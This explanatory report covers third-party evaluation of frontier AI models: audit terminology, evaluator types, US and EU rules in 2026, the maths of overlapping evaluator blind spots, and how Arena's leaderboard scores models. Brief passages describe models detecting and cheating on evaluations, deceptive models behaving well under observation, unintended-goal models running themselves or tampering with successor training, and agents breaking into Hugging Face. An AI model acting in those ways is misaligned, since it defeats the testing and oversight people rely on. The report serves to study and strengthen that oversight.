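# Outside evaluation of frontier AI models: public leaderboards, contracted risk assessments and open scrutiny

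## Who tests frontier models, and what the words mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at a year behind the best model. The company that trains a frontier model, called its developer, tests it first. These tests cover ordinary performance and catastrophic risk: help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the AI. In outside evaluation, also called third-party evaluation, a body that the developer does not own or govern measures the model or the developer's practices.

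Developers know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from a good result. Outsiders can have less of a stake in the result, though most have little more access than a paying customer. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that nobody has a perfect way to determine how safe a given model is, and treats evaluations as the best tool available.

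### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit

Companies, journalists and governments use these four words almost interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues separate them, which matters in practice because a company that has passed one kind of check may not have passed another. Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen.

An *evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, or of the organisation that runs it. For example, an evaluator might ask the model several hundred questions about laboratory work and count the right answers. A more expensive design is a trial in which two groups of untrained people attempt a harmless substitute for the real work, one with the model's help and the other with only a search engine. The first group might complete 40 per cent of the steps and the second 35. This counts as an evaluation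 even if nobody has made a claim about the model, and the result does not establish whether a five-point gap is dangerous.

*Verification* establishes whether a specific claim is true. No number of failed attempts could prove that a model cannot help a novice, since the next novice may ask better questions and succeed. The developer can make a narrower claim that is checkable, such as that novices with the model did no better in its trial than novices without it, and that the version it tested is the one it is releasing. A verifier can then ask for the raw data, redo the statistics and compare the tested and released versions, perhaps without querying the model at all.

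Developers seldom make claims that narrow. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring the danger. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release will pass verification easily. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

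*Assessment* means evaluation, verification or both, and includes informal work. A biologist who spends an afternoon questioning the public version of a model and then writes a blog post has made an assessment.

An *audit* is much stricter. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a stated standard. Suppose the developer's safety policy requires a novice trial before every release and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The auditor would check the trial data and the filter's logs, interview the staff who ran both, and find out whether anyone overruled them. The company could fail because the filter was off for a month, even if the model could not help a novice. It could also pass with a dangerous model if the standard is lax.

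Brundage and colleagues also require auditors of frontier developers to have deep, secure access to non-public information. As of December 2025, they found no auditing in the industry that met their full definition. The developer Anthropic had written a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous capabilities, reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues considered work like this the closest to meeting their definition. They counted the review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

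### What a tester can see, and what can go wrong

With *black-box access*, a tester can only send prompts and read the replies. *White-box access* also lets the tester see the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), the architecture, the training data and the model's internal computations as it produces an answer. *Gray-box access* falls between the two and might include a sample of internal logs, the raw scores used to choose the model's next word, or the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often hide from ordinary users. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field.

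The version of the model a tester can use matters as much as the depth of access. Asking the public product about pathogens mostly tests its safeguards, because the model has been trained to refuse and separate filters may stop the exchange. To learn what the model could do without them, the tester needs a version with few safeguards, often called "helpful-only". A tester may learn more about the model's abilities with pathogens from black-box access to that version than from much deeper access to the public one.

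*Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show the most it can do, including better prompts, extra software tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. A weak result can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not try hard enough. An evaluator who gives up on the pathogen questions after two days has learnt little about what a determined person could extract in six months. The time and computing power available to a tester therefore affect what a test can prove.

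The other standing difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that treats a pathogen question as a test may refuse it or answer badly, even though it would have helped a real user. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn when one is under way, so testers must guess how the model would behave unobserved (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Access to the chain of thought helps somewhat, since it may include a remark that a prompt looks artificial, but a model need not write down everything that shapes its answer.

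Evaluators also distinguish *capability*, what a model can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. The pathogen claim concerns capability, while whether a model deceives its users is a question of propensity. Evaluation awareness undermines tests of propensity most, because a deceptive model would behave well when it knew it was being observed.

### Four kinds of outside evaluator

| Kind of evaluator | What it can see | Who pays | What it produces |
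|---|---|---|---|
| Voting crowds | Pairs of answers to the voters' own prompts | Investors, and customers of the leaderboard company's evaluation service | A public ranking by preference |
| Contracted assessors | Whatever the agreement with the developer allows | Donors, and in some cases developers | Reports on dangerous capabilities or on a developer's case for safety |
| Government institutes | Models that developers share before release, occasionally with chain of thought and internal documents | Taxpayers | Findings for developers and officials, some of them public |
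| Uncontracted researchers | The public product and published documents | Universities, grant-makers, employers, or nobody | Papers, bug reports and articles |

Arena, formerly LMArena, has the best-known voting crowd. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its voters are unpaid, but its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put the company's valuation at $3.1 billion that October. The votes record which answer people liked better, so they have almost no bearing on the pathogen claim.

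Contracted assessors, or simply assessors, are outside organisations that work under an agreement with the developer. Examples include METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Twelve research organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) defines independence as no ownership or governance by a frontier company, no other significant business with one, and no payment that depends on the findings. Critics question the members' other funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members relied as they grew on donations from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk, and that their staff and boards overlap with one another and with the industry.

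The two government institutes that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article also reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

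Uncontracted researchers include academics, security specialists, journalists and hobbyists. They don't need anyone's permission to publish, but they have the least access to most frontier models. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone with enough computing power can examine the weights directly once the developer releases them. A graduate student may be able to study such a model in more depth than a contracted assessor can study a closed one.

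The four kinds do not cover every case. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Each is literally a third party to the other, but also a direct competitor.

### One model, from training to release

While a model is training, its developer periodically saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer's own staff test them. Outsiders have traditionally had no part in this stage.

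By April employees are using an unfinished version to write code and run experiments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe loss-of-control risks in this period of internal use. A model with goals that its developer did not intend might run itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo cites this as a failure that late testing could not have caught, because it arose well before there was a final version to test.

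In June the developer chooses a final checkpoint, which is when contracted assessors and government institutes have usually started testing. Axios found that in some cases testers had days where they once had weeks, and that several testers often shared a single connection with a usage cap. Voters on Arena's platform may also use the model around this time without knowing it, because developers try out models there, although LMArena states that it publishes scores only for publicly available models.

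When the model is released at the end of June, uncontracted researchers begin testing it and it enters the public ranking. The developer then keeps changing it. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments were one-off and that companies frequently updated their systems without letting assessors test them again, so a careful report from June may describe a version that no customer is using by September. Some models are never released. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, and then neither the crowd nor the uncontracted researchers will test it.

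Embedded evaluators, assessors whose staff work inside the developer, would move the first outside check from June back towards January.

### From benchmarks to agreements

For years outside testing mostly meant academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that university researchers published in 2020. Developers ran the benchmarks themselves and reported their own scores. Outsiders began testing for catastrophic risk before release in earnest with GPT-4, which launched in March 2023. OpenAI gave the model to a small team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an Asterisk interview with the team's leader, Beth Barnes, describes the threshold for danger as whether a model could plausibly replicate itself on its own, with no humans resisting. Barnes told TIME that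 METR would probably grow less sure of its assessments as models improved. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that said companies must share "rigorous independent test results" with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In August 2026, the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework under an order that asks companies to show the government powerful models before release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The public still could not read the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, leaders of frontier companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledge but warned that it might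 achieve little without resources and real influence on decisions. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). Independent audits were one of the accord's main points, though Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as a continuation of self-regulation.

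OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In early December the six signatories of the accord accepted dates for their commitments. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are still voluntary, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

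## The argument for many outside evaluators where regulation lags

Supporters of outside evaluation see it as a way to keep watch on frontier models while legislators are still arguing about the rules. Their case has five premises:

1. Frontier models change faster than legislators and regulators can write rules for them.
2. Regulators lack the staff, expertise and access to measure the models themselves.
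3. Developers have a conflict of interest when they grade their own models.
4. Many outsiders together can supply the missing measurement.
5. Their findings reach someone who is able to act on them.

There is good evidence that a gap exists, but it is much less certain that outside evaluators can fill it. That depends on how often they make the same mistakes and on whether anyone with power over a model's release uses their findings.

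### Where the idea comes from

Legal scholars call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the *pacing problem*, a term Gary Marchant popularised in a 2011 volume on emerging technologies. David Collingridge had described the underlying bind in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to regulate it well, and by the time the harms are plain, the technology is expensive to change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bind for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective policies by acting early or leave people exposed to serious risks by waiting.

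Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way around the problem in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a limit on some kind of accident, and license private regulators whose methods achieved them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these firms but could choose which. Competition would push the firms towards better and cheaper methods, and officials would supervise the firms instead of the models. The scheme still needs a government that can force developers to buy and can tell a good private regulator from a lax one, because otherwise developers will pick the most lenient.

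In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho studied audits in finance, health and environmental protection. They found that outside auditors depend heavily on institutional arrangements, including rights of access, accreditation and some duty on the company to respond. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold algorithm developers accountable. People who cite the paper in favour of outside scrutiny sometimes omit this conclusion.

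*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, makes the argument from numbers most clearly. It recommends "trust but verify" and supports third-party assessment partly on the grounds that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI systems, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added the term *evaluation gap*, which means that a system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. More evaluators will not close that gap if they all run the same kind of test.

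### Slow rules, and who slows them

California's record supports the claim that law moves slowly. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess risks and adopt safeguards before release, subject to third-party auditing, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, had no audit requirement. In September 2026, two years after SB 1047 passed, he signed SB 813, which set up a voluntary scheme for outside verification.

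Congress has been slower still. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act, the toughest of the current proposals, passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Much of this delay is political, though. Newsom declined to sign a finished bill in 2024. A law also doesn't have to include the technical details that go out of date. SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk practices and directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025).

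Evaluators also struggle to keep pace. An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Outsiders' main advantage here is that they can rewrite a test without a vote.

### What governments can measure

The claim that regulators lack access is weaker now in the United States, because the White House framework of August 2026 asks companies to show the government powerful models before release. Regulators' lack of staff and stability is easier to document. A new director of CAISSI, the American testing centre, lasted days in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later, ABC News reported. The head of the centre's parent institute now also runs the centre. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing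 its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

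All of this comes from anonymous sources, but the two accounts rely on different people and broadly agree. Critics fear that the centre will change or tone down its findings to suit the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring it prominence and money. Outsiders cannot check whether the centre has softened its findings, because it no longer publishes them.

The British institute shows that governments can measure models well. Its budget is far larger than CAISI's, which suggests that the American centre's weakness comes more from a budget decision than from any inherent limit on governments. Both budgets are small by the industry's standards. By June, Arena, the leaderboard company, had more annualised revenue from paid evaluation than the two institutes' yearly budgets combined.

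The European Commission, unlike the British institute, can compel a developer to hand over a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. A regulator with these powers can bring in expertise it lacks, and the experts don't depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

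### Developers as judges of their own models

The California report cites the tobacco industry as a warning about self-assessment. It argues that companies can distort public understanding even when evidence against them exists, so disclosure needs independent verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies that argument to California's own law, warning that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, officials might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

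Developers have reasons to find faults in their own products. A product that deletes a customer's files, for example, costs them sales. These incentives work well when a failure is quick, visible and easy to trace, but badly for catastrophic risk, where the harm would fall mostly on people who aren't the company's customers and might be too large for the company to pay for.

Using outside assessors reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues found that when assessors rely on non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

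### Five evaluators and one flaw

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of five evaluators has a one-in-two chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The best argument for having many evaluators is that they can be quite reliable together even when each is unreliable alone.

Now suppose that all five run the same test suite in the same way. If the suite has no question that exposes the flaw, they all miss it, so the chance of that stays at 50 per cent. Two evaluators with independent methods would both miss the flaw only 25 per cent of the time, at less than half the cost.

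Most real groups fall in between. If *n* evaluators share a blind spot in a fraction *s* of cases, where they succeed or fail together, and are independent in the rest, the chance that all of them miss is 0.5*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.5ⁿ.

| Share of cases with a common blind spot | All 5 miss | All 20 miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 27% | 25% |
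| 100% | 50% | 50% |

At an overlap of 20 per cent, adding fifteen evaluators to the original five lowers the risk from 12.5 to 10 per cent. Keeping the original five and halving their overlap lowers it to 8 per cent. Adding evaluators never lowers the risk below half of the overlap.

Evaluators can also miss the same flaws without sharing anything, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, and each evaluator misses 10 per cent of those, while the other half are hard, and each evaluator misses 90 per cent of those. Each evaluator still misses half of all flaws on average, but about 30 per cent of flaws, nearly all of them hard, will escape all five evaluators.

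Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

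Evaluations of frontier models probably overlap for several reasons. Many evaluators use the same public benchmarks because they cost little and make results comparable. Assessors who test a model just before release often get the same version and the same few days, so they will all miss a flaw that takes a month to elicit. Bak-Coleman's complaint that evaluation organisations share funders, staff and board members is also relevant, because people with similar training tend to look in similar places. Evaluation awareness may be the worst case, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them can pass several even if the evaluators have no connection to one another.

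I know of no way to read the size of this overlap off a list of evaluators' names.

More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If each of the five independently flags a harmless model 10 per cent of the time, at least one will do so 41 per cent of the time. A developer or regulator that stopped every release on a single warning would stop many harmless ones. Requiring three of the five to agree would cut the false alarms to about 1 per cent. But if each evaluator catches a real flaw half the time, the group would also catch it only half the time, no better than one evaluator alone. To keep the benefit of having several evaluators, someone has to investigate each lone warning, which takes skill, access and authority.

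So an extra evaluator is most useful when it does something the others don't. A government institute with classified knowledge of weapons, a contracted assessor with access to internal logs and a hobbyist who tries strange prompts probably duplicate less of each other's work than five firms that ask the same biology questions.

### What the laws require

By early December 2026, governments had adopted or proposed very different rules on outside evaluation.

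| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, and may use none |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary assessment by verification organisations; a state registry of auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; no duty to hire an evaluator |
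| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, with binding duties behind it | Independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| White House testing framework | Final since August 2026, but secret | Government review before release; other terms unknown |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organisations; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organisations; federal approval before release |
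| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies |

Under SB 53, evidence comes mainly from developers. They must publish a safety framework, release a report on each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while government bodies verify what they claim. The law makes it easier to catch a company after something has gone wrong or an employee has come forward than to check a claim in advance. New York's law follows the same pattern. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

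California's SB 813 is meant to supply the missing outside evaluators. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate press release on the signing. State Assembly staff described these organisations as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. AB 1405 adds a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best with defined expectations, and called the two laws a small step towards them.

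The accord between the White House and six AI companies sets the deadline for hiring auditors a month before the deadline for minimum internal standards on safety controls, Stan reported. The auditors may therefore arrive before there are any standards to audit against, and those standards will be the companies' own.

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further than any American law in the table. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer may skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one that it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators can release developers from the duty.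 Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. But the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those who break it.

All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to do the testing, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. SAFE would have government staff test models before a company uses them internally or releases them. This would solve the access problem, but it would require a much larger and more stable testing centre than the United States has now.

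### Who can act on a finding

An accurate finding helps only if it reaches someone who can delay a release, demand a fix or withdraw a product. The developer always has that power, but how often developers use it is an empirical question. The argument for outside evaluation as a substitute for regulation cannot rely on that power alone, because a developer with a conflict of interest may ignore a finding for the same reasons it might have hidden one.

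In the United States that other party is in practice the White House, and outsiders can't see how it decides. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the testing framework under freedom of information law in August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the administration had not disclosed what the framework contains, which companies take part or what legal authority it rests on. Allen argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

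The government answered quickly, with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that grey boxes covered nearly all of the text and that the first pages revealed little new except the names of two officials. The two sides reached an agreement later in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents afterward, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

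Protect Democracy is a party to the case. Secrecy also has some justification, since publishing a list of tests might help developers train for them. That could explain withholding the test questions, but it is harder to see why it would justify withholding the list of participating companies or the legal basis. Because of the secrecy, an outside evaluator who finds that a model gives useful help with a pathogen cannot know whether that result would count against release, or even which office to tell.

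Although the framework is voluntary in name, Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing regime, in which no advanced model could go on sale without approval, as in effect formalising what the US administration already does. If they are right, the administration can already stop a model from going on sale, but it has no published criteria for doing so and no route for outside findings to reach the decision.

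### Whether voluntary evaluation delays binding rules

Some critics accept that outside evaluation is useful but worry about its political effects. A company that has hired assessors can tell legislators that the problem is under control, and busy legislators may welcome that assurance. ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate in September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to make audits mandatory and independent. Weak laws might do similar damage. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress could forestall stronger regulation just when legislators seemed open to it.

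The reply is that a law requiring audits would need people who can do them, methods that work and a standard to apply, and voluntary work is how all three develop. Newsom stressed the evidence dilemma when he vetoed SB 1047, and outside testing is one way to produce the evidence. Some of the expertise also moves into government. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports. Bogen expects SB 813 and AB 1405 to lead to more required audits. The trade associations that opposed SB 813 may have expected the same, since a scheme that stayed voluntary would cost their members little.

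Events since September favour the reply, though not decisively. Despite the White House accord, members of Congress had produced three bills by early December that would let the government block a model. Two of them rely on the kind of organisation that voluntary evaluation has built up. None has passed, and the summer's incidents with AI agents may explain the new interest better than evaluators' work does.

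The worry about delay applies most strongly when companies offer voluntary evaluation in exchange for relief from binding rules, for example through a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws.

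## Crowd-sourced leaderboards: how votes become a ranking

A crowd-sourced leaderboard needs neither a law nor privileged access to a developer's systems. It depends on visitors who compare two answers and say which they like better. The main example is Arena, which opened as Chatbot Arena under LMSYS, a collaboration of university researchers, and took its present name in January 2026. A private company, Arena Intelligence, owns it. In June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes to date. The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November used 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

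### One vote

Suppose a visitor asks whether a bakery plan is sound if the shop would sell 200 loaves a day at £4 each and have costs of £900 a day. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. Model A's answer is long and full of praise, with bold headings and a suggested name for the shop. Model B's two-sentence answer is that 200 loaves at £4 bring in £800, so the bakery would lose £100 a day.

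The visitor can ask follow-up questions, and then votes for A or B, calls it a tie, or rejects both answers. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, then draws a new pair for the next comparison. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count if they are cast after the reveal or come from a separate mode in which users choose the two models themselves.

Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote, which is one reason *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's records to study how people's standards change. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper, explains that the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because people mark to different standards, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The team also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model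 or its maker by name, because this could reveal which model was answering.

Since May 2026, some votes have come from people who had not chosen to compare models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment that turned 10 per cent of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena now counts these votes, which come from longer conversations with harder prompts and more coding, so the mix of questions behind the ranking has changed.

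### From votes to scores

Arena converts the votes into one score per model with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*a* − *b*)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The chance is therefore 1/1.56, or 64 per cent.

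| Lead in points | Share of votes the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 200 points to every model's score would leave them all the same, so a score of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

The formula also assumes that leads add up. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200 and should win 76 per cent of the votes between them. Real votes may not fit this pattern. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A beats C in only 70 of 100. No set of scores reproduces all three results. The fitting procedure, called maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Here it puts A about 83 points above B and B about 83 points above C, which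 predicts 62, 62 and 72 per cent.

The procedure is the same with hundreds of models, and each model's score depends on all the others' results. A model that has never been compared directly with the top-ranked model can still be scored relative to it through opponents they share.

Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' scores after each game. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits chess because players improve or decline. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so it makes more sense to estimate its score from all of its votes at once. Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which does this, because it gave better statistical estimates.

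The basic formula has only two outcomes, so ties need separate treatment. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to model ties directly. A simpler approach counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls scores closer together. Arena also publishes a version of the ranking without ties, in which the gap between first and tenth place is 36 points instead of 29. Comparing the vote counts in the two versions suggests that about a quarter of the leading models' votes are ties.

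### Which models meet

Arena draws some pairs of models more often than others. Comparing the best model with one of the worst adds little information, because the outcome is nearly certain. The founding paper's sampling rule favours pairs whose next vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation based on about 214,000 real votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the scores themselves, at 16,400 votes versus 17,200.

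Under its leaderboard policy, LMArena also gave each new model five times the normal sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, so that its score would settle quickly.

Uncorrected, uneven sampling could distort the scores. Suppose A does better against B than their scores predict, and the site shows that pair ten times as often as any other. A's score would rise because the pair appears so often. The fit therefore weights each vote by one divided by the probability of drawing its pair, so a vote on a common pair counts for less. The resulting scores approximate those the models would have if every pair met equally often.

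Anyone can use *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, to repeat this calculation on the votes the company releases. LMArena releases only some of the votes, so outsiders can check the method more easily than they can check the published rankings.

### Why neighbouring ranks are often ties

Each score comes with a confidence interval. In Arena's text ranking of 18 November 2026, two Google models led with 1,526 ± 10 and 1,522 ± 5. If Arena repeatedly collected fresh votes and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would give.

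The widths follow roughly from the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, the margin of error on a win rate is about 98/√*n* percentage points for *n* votes, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. One percentage point is worth about seven rating points, so the first model's 4,273 votes give a margin of about 10 rating points, and the second's 20,779 give about 5.

A model with a four-point lead over another wins 50.6 per cent of votes against the other. Arena would need more than 100,000 votes on each model to separate two with scores this close, and both might be obsolete before it collected that many.

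Since November 2025, Arena has published two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by score and allows no ties. A company that advertises "number one" is quoting this rank. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends exceed its lower end. In the table of 18 November, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had a raw rank of 24th, with a score of 1,485 ± 10. Eight models had intervals entirely above its own, so its best possible rank was ninth. Its worst was 50th.

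The intervals reflect only random variation in which votes were collected. A score can also be distorted by a crowd with unusual tastes, by the private testing of many versions that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines, or by deliberate vote manipulation. More votes narrow the interval even when the score is distorted.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In 2024 Arena's own team wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. They suspected that voters were rewarding long, well-formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested this by adding four terms to the regression that produces the scores. The terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. The adjusted model is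 roughly

log-odds that A wins = difference in model scores + *g*₁ × length difference + *g*₂ × headings difference + *g*₃ × bold difference + *g*₄ × lists difference

and the regression estimates the model scores and the four *g* values together. The length term is a proportion, the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) then count as nearly equal, at 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

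Suppose two models are equally good, but one usually writes longer answers and wins 60 per cent of the votes between them. The unadjusted fit gives that model a lead of about 70 points. The adjusted fit can also draw on votes between every other pair of models, and on comparisons where the usually terse model wrote the longer answer. If longer answers tend to have the same advantage across all these comparisons, the length term accounts for the lead and the two models get about the same score.

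Length mattered far more than anything else. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later version of the analysis, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, against 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most frontier models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place.

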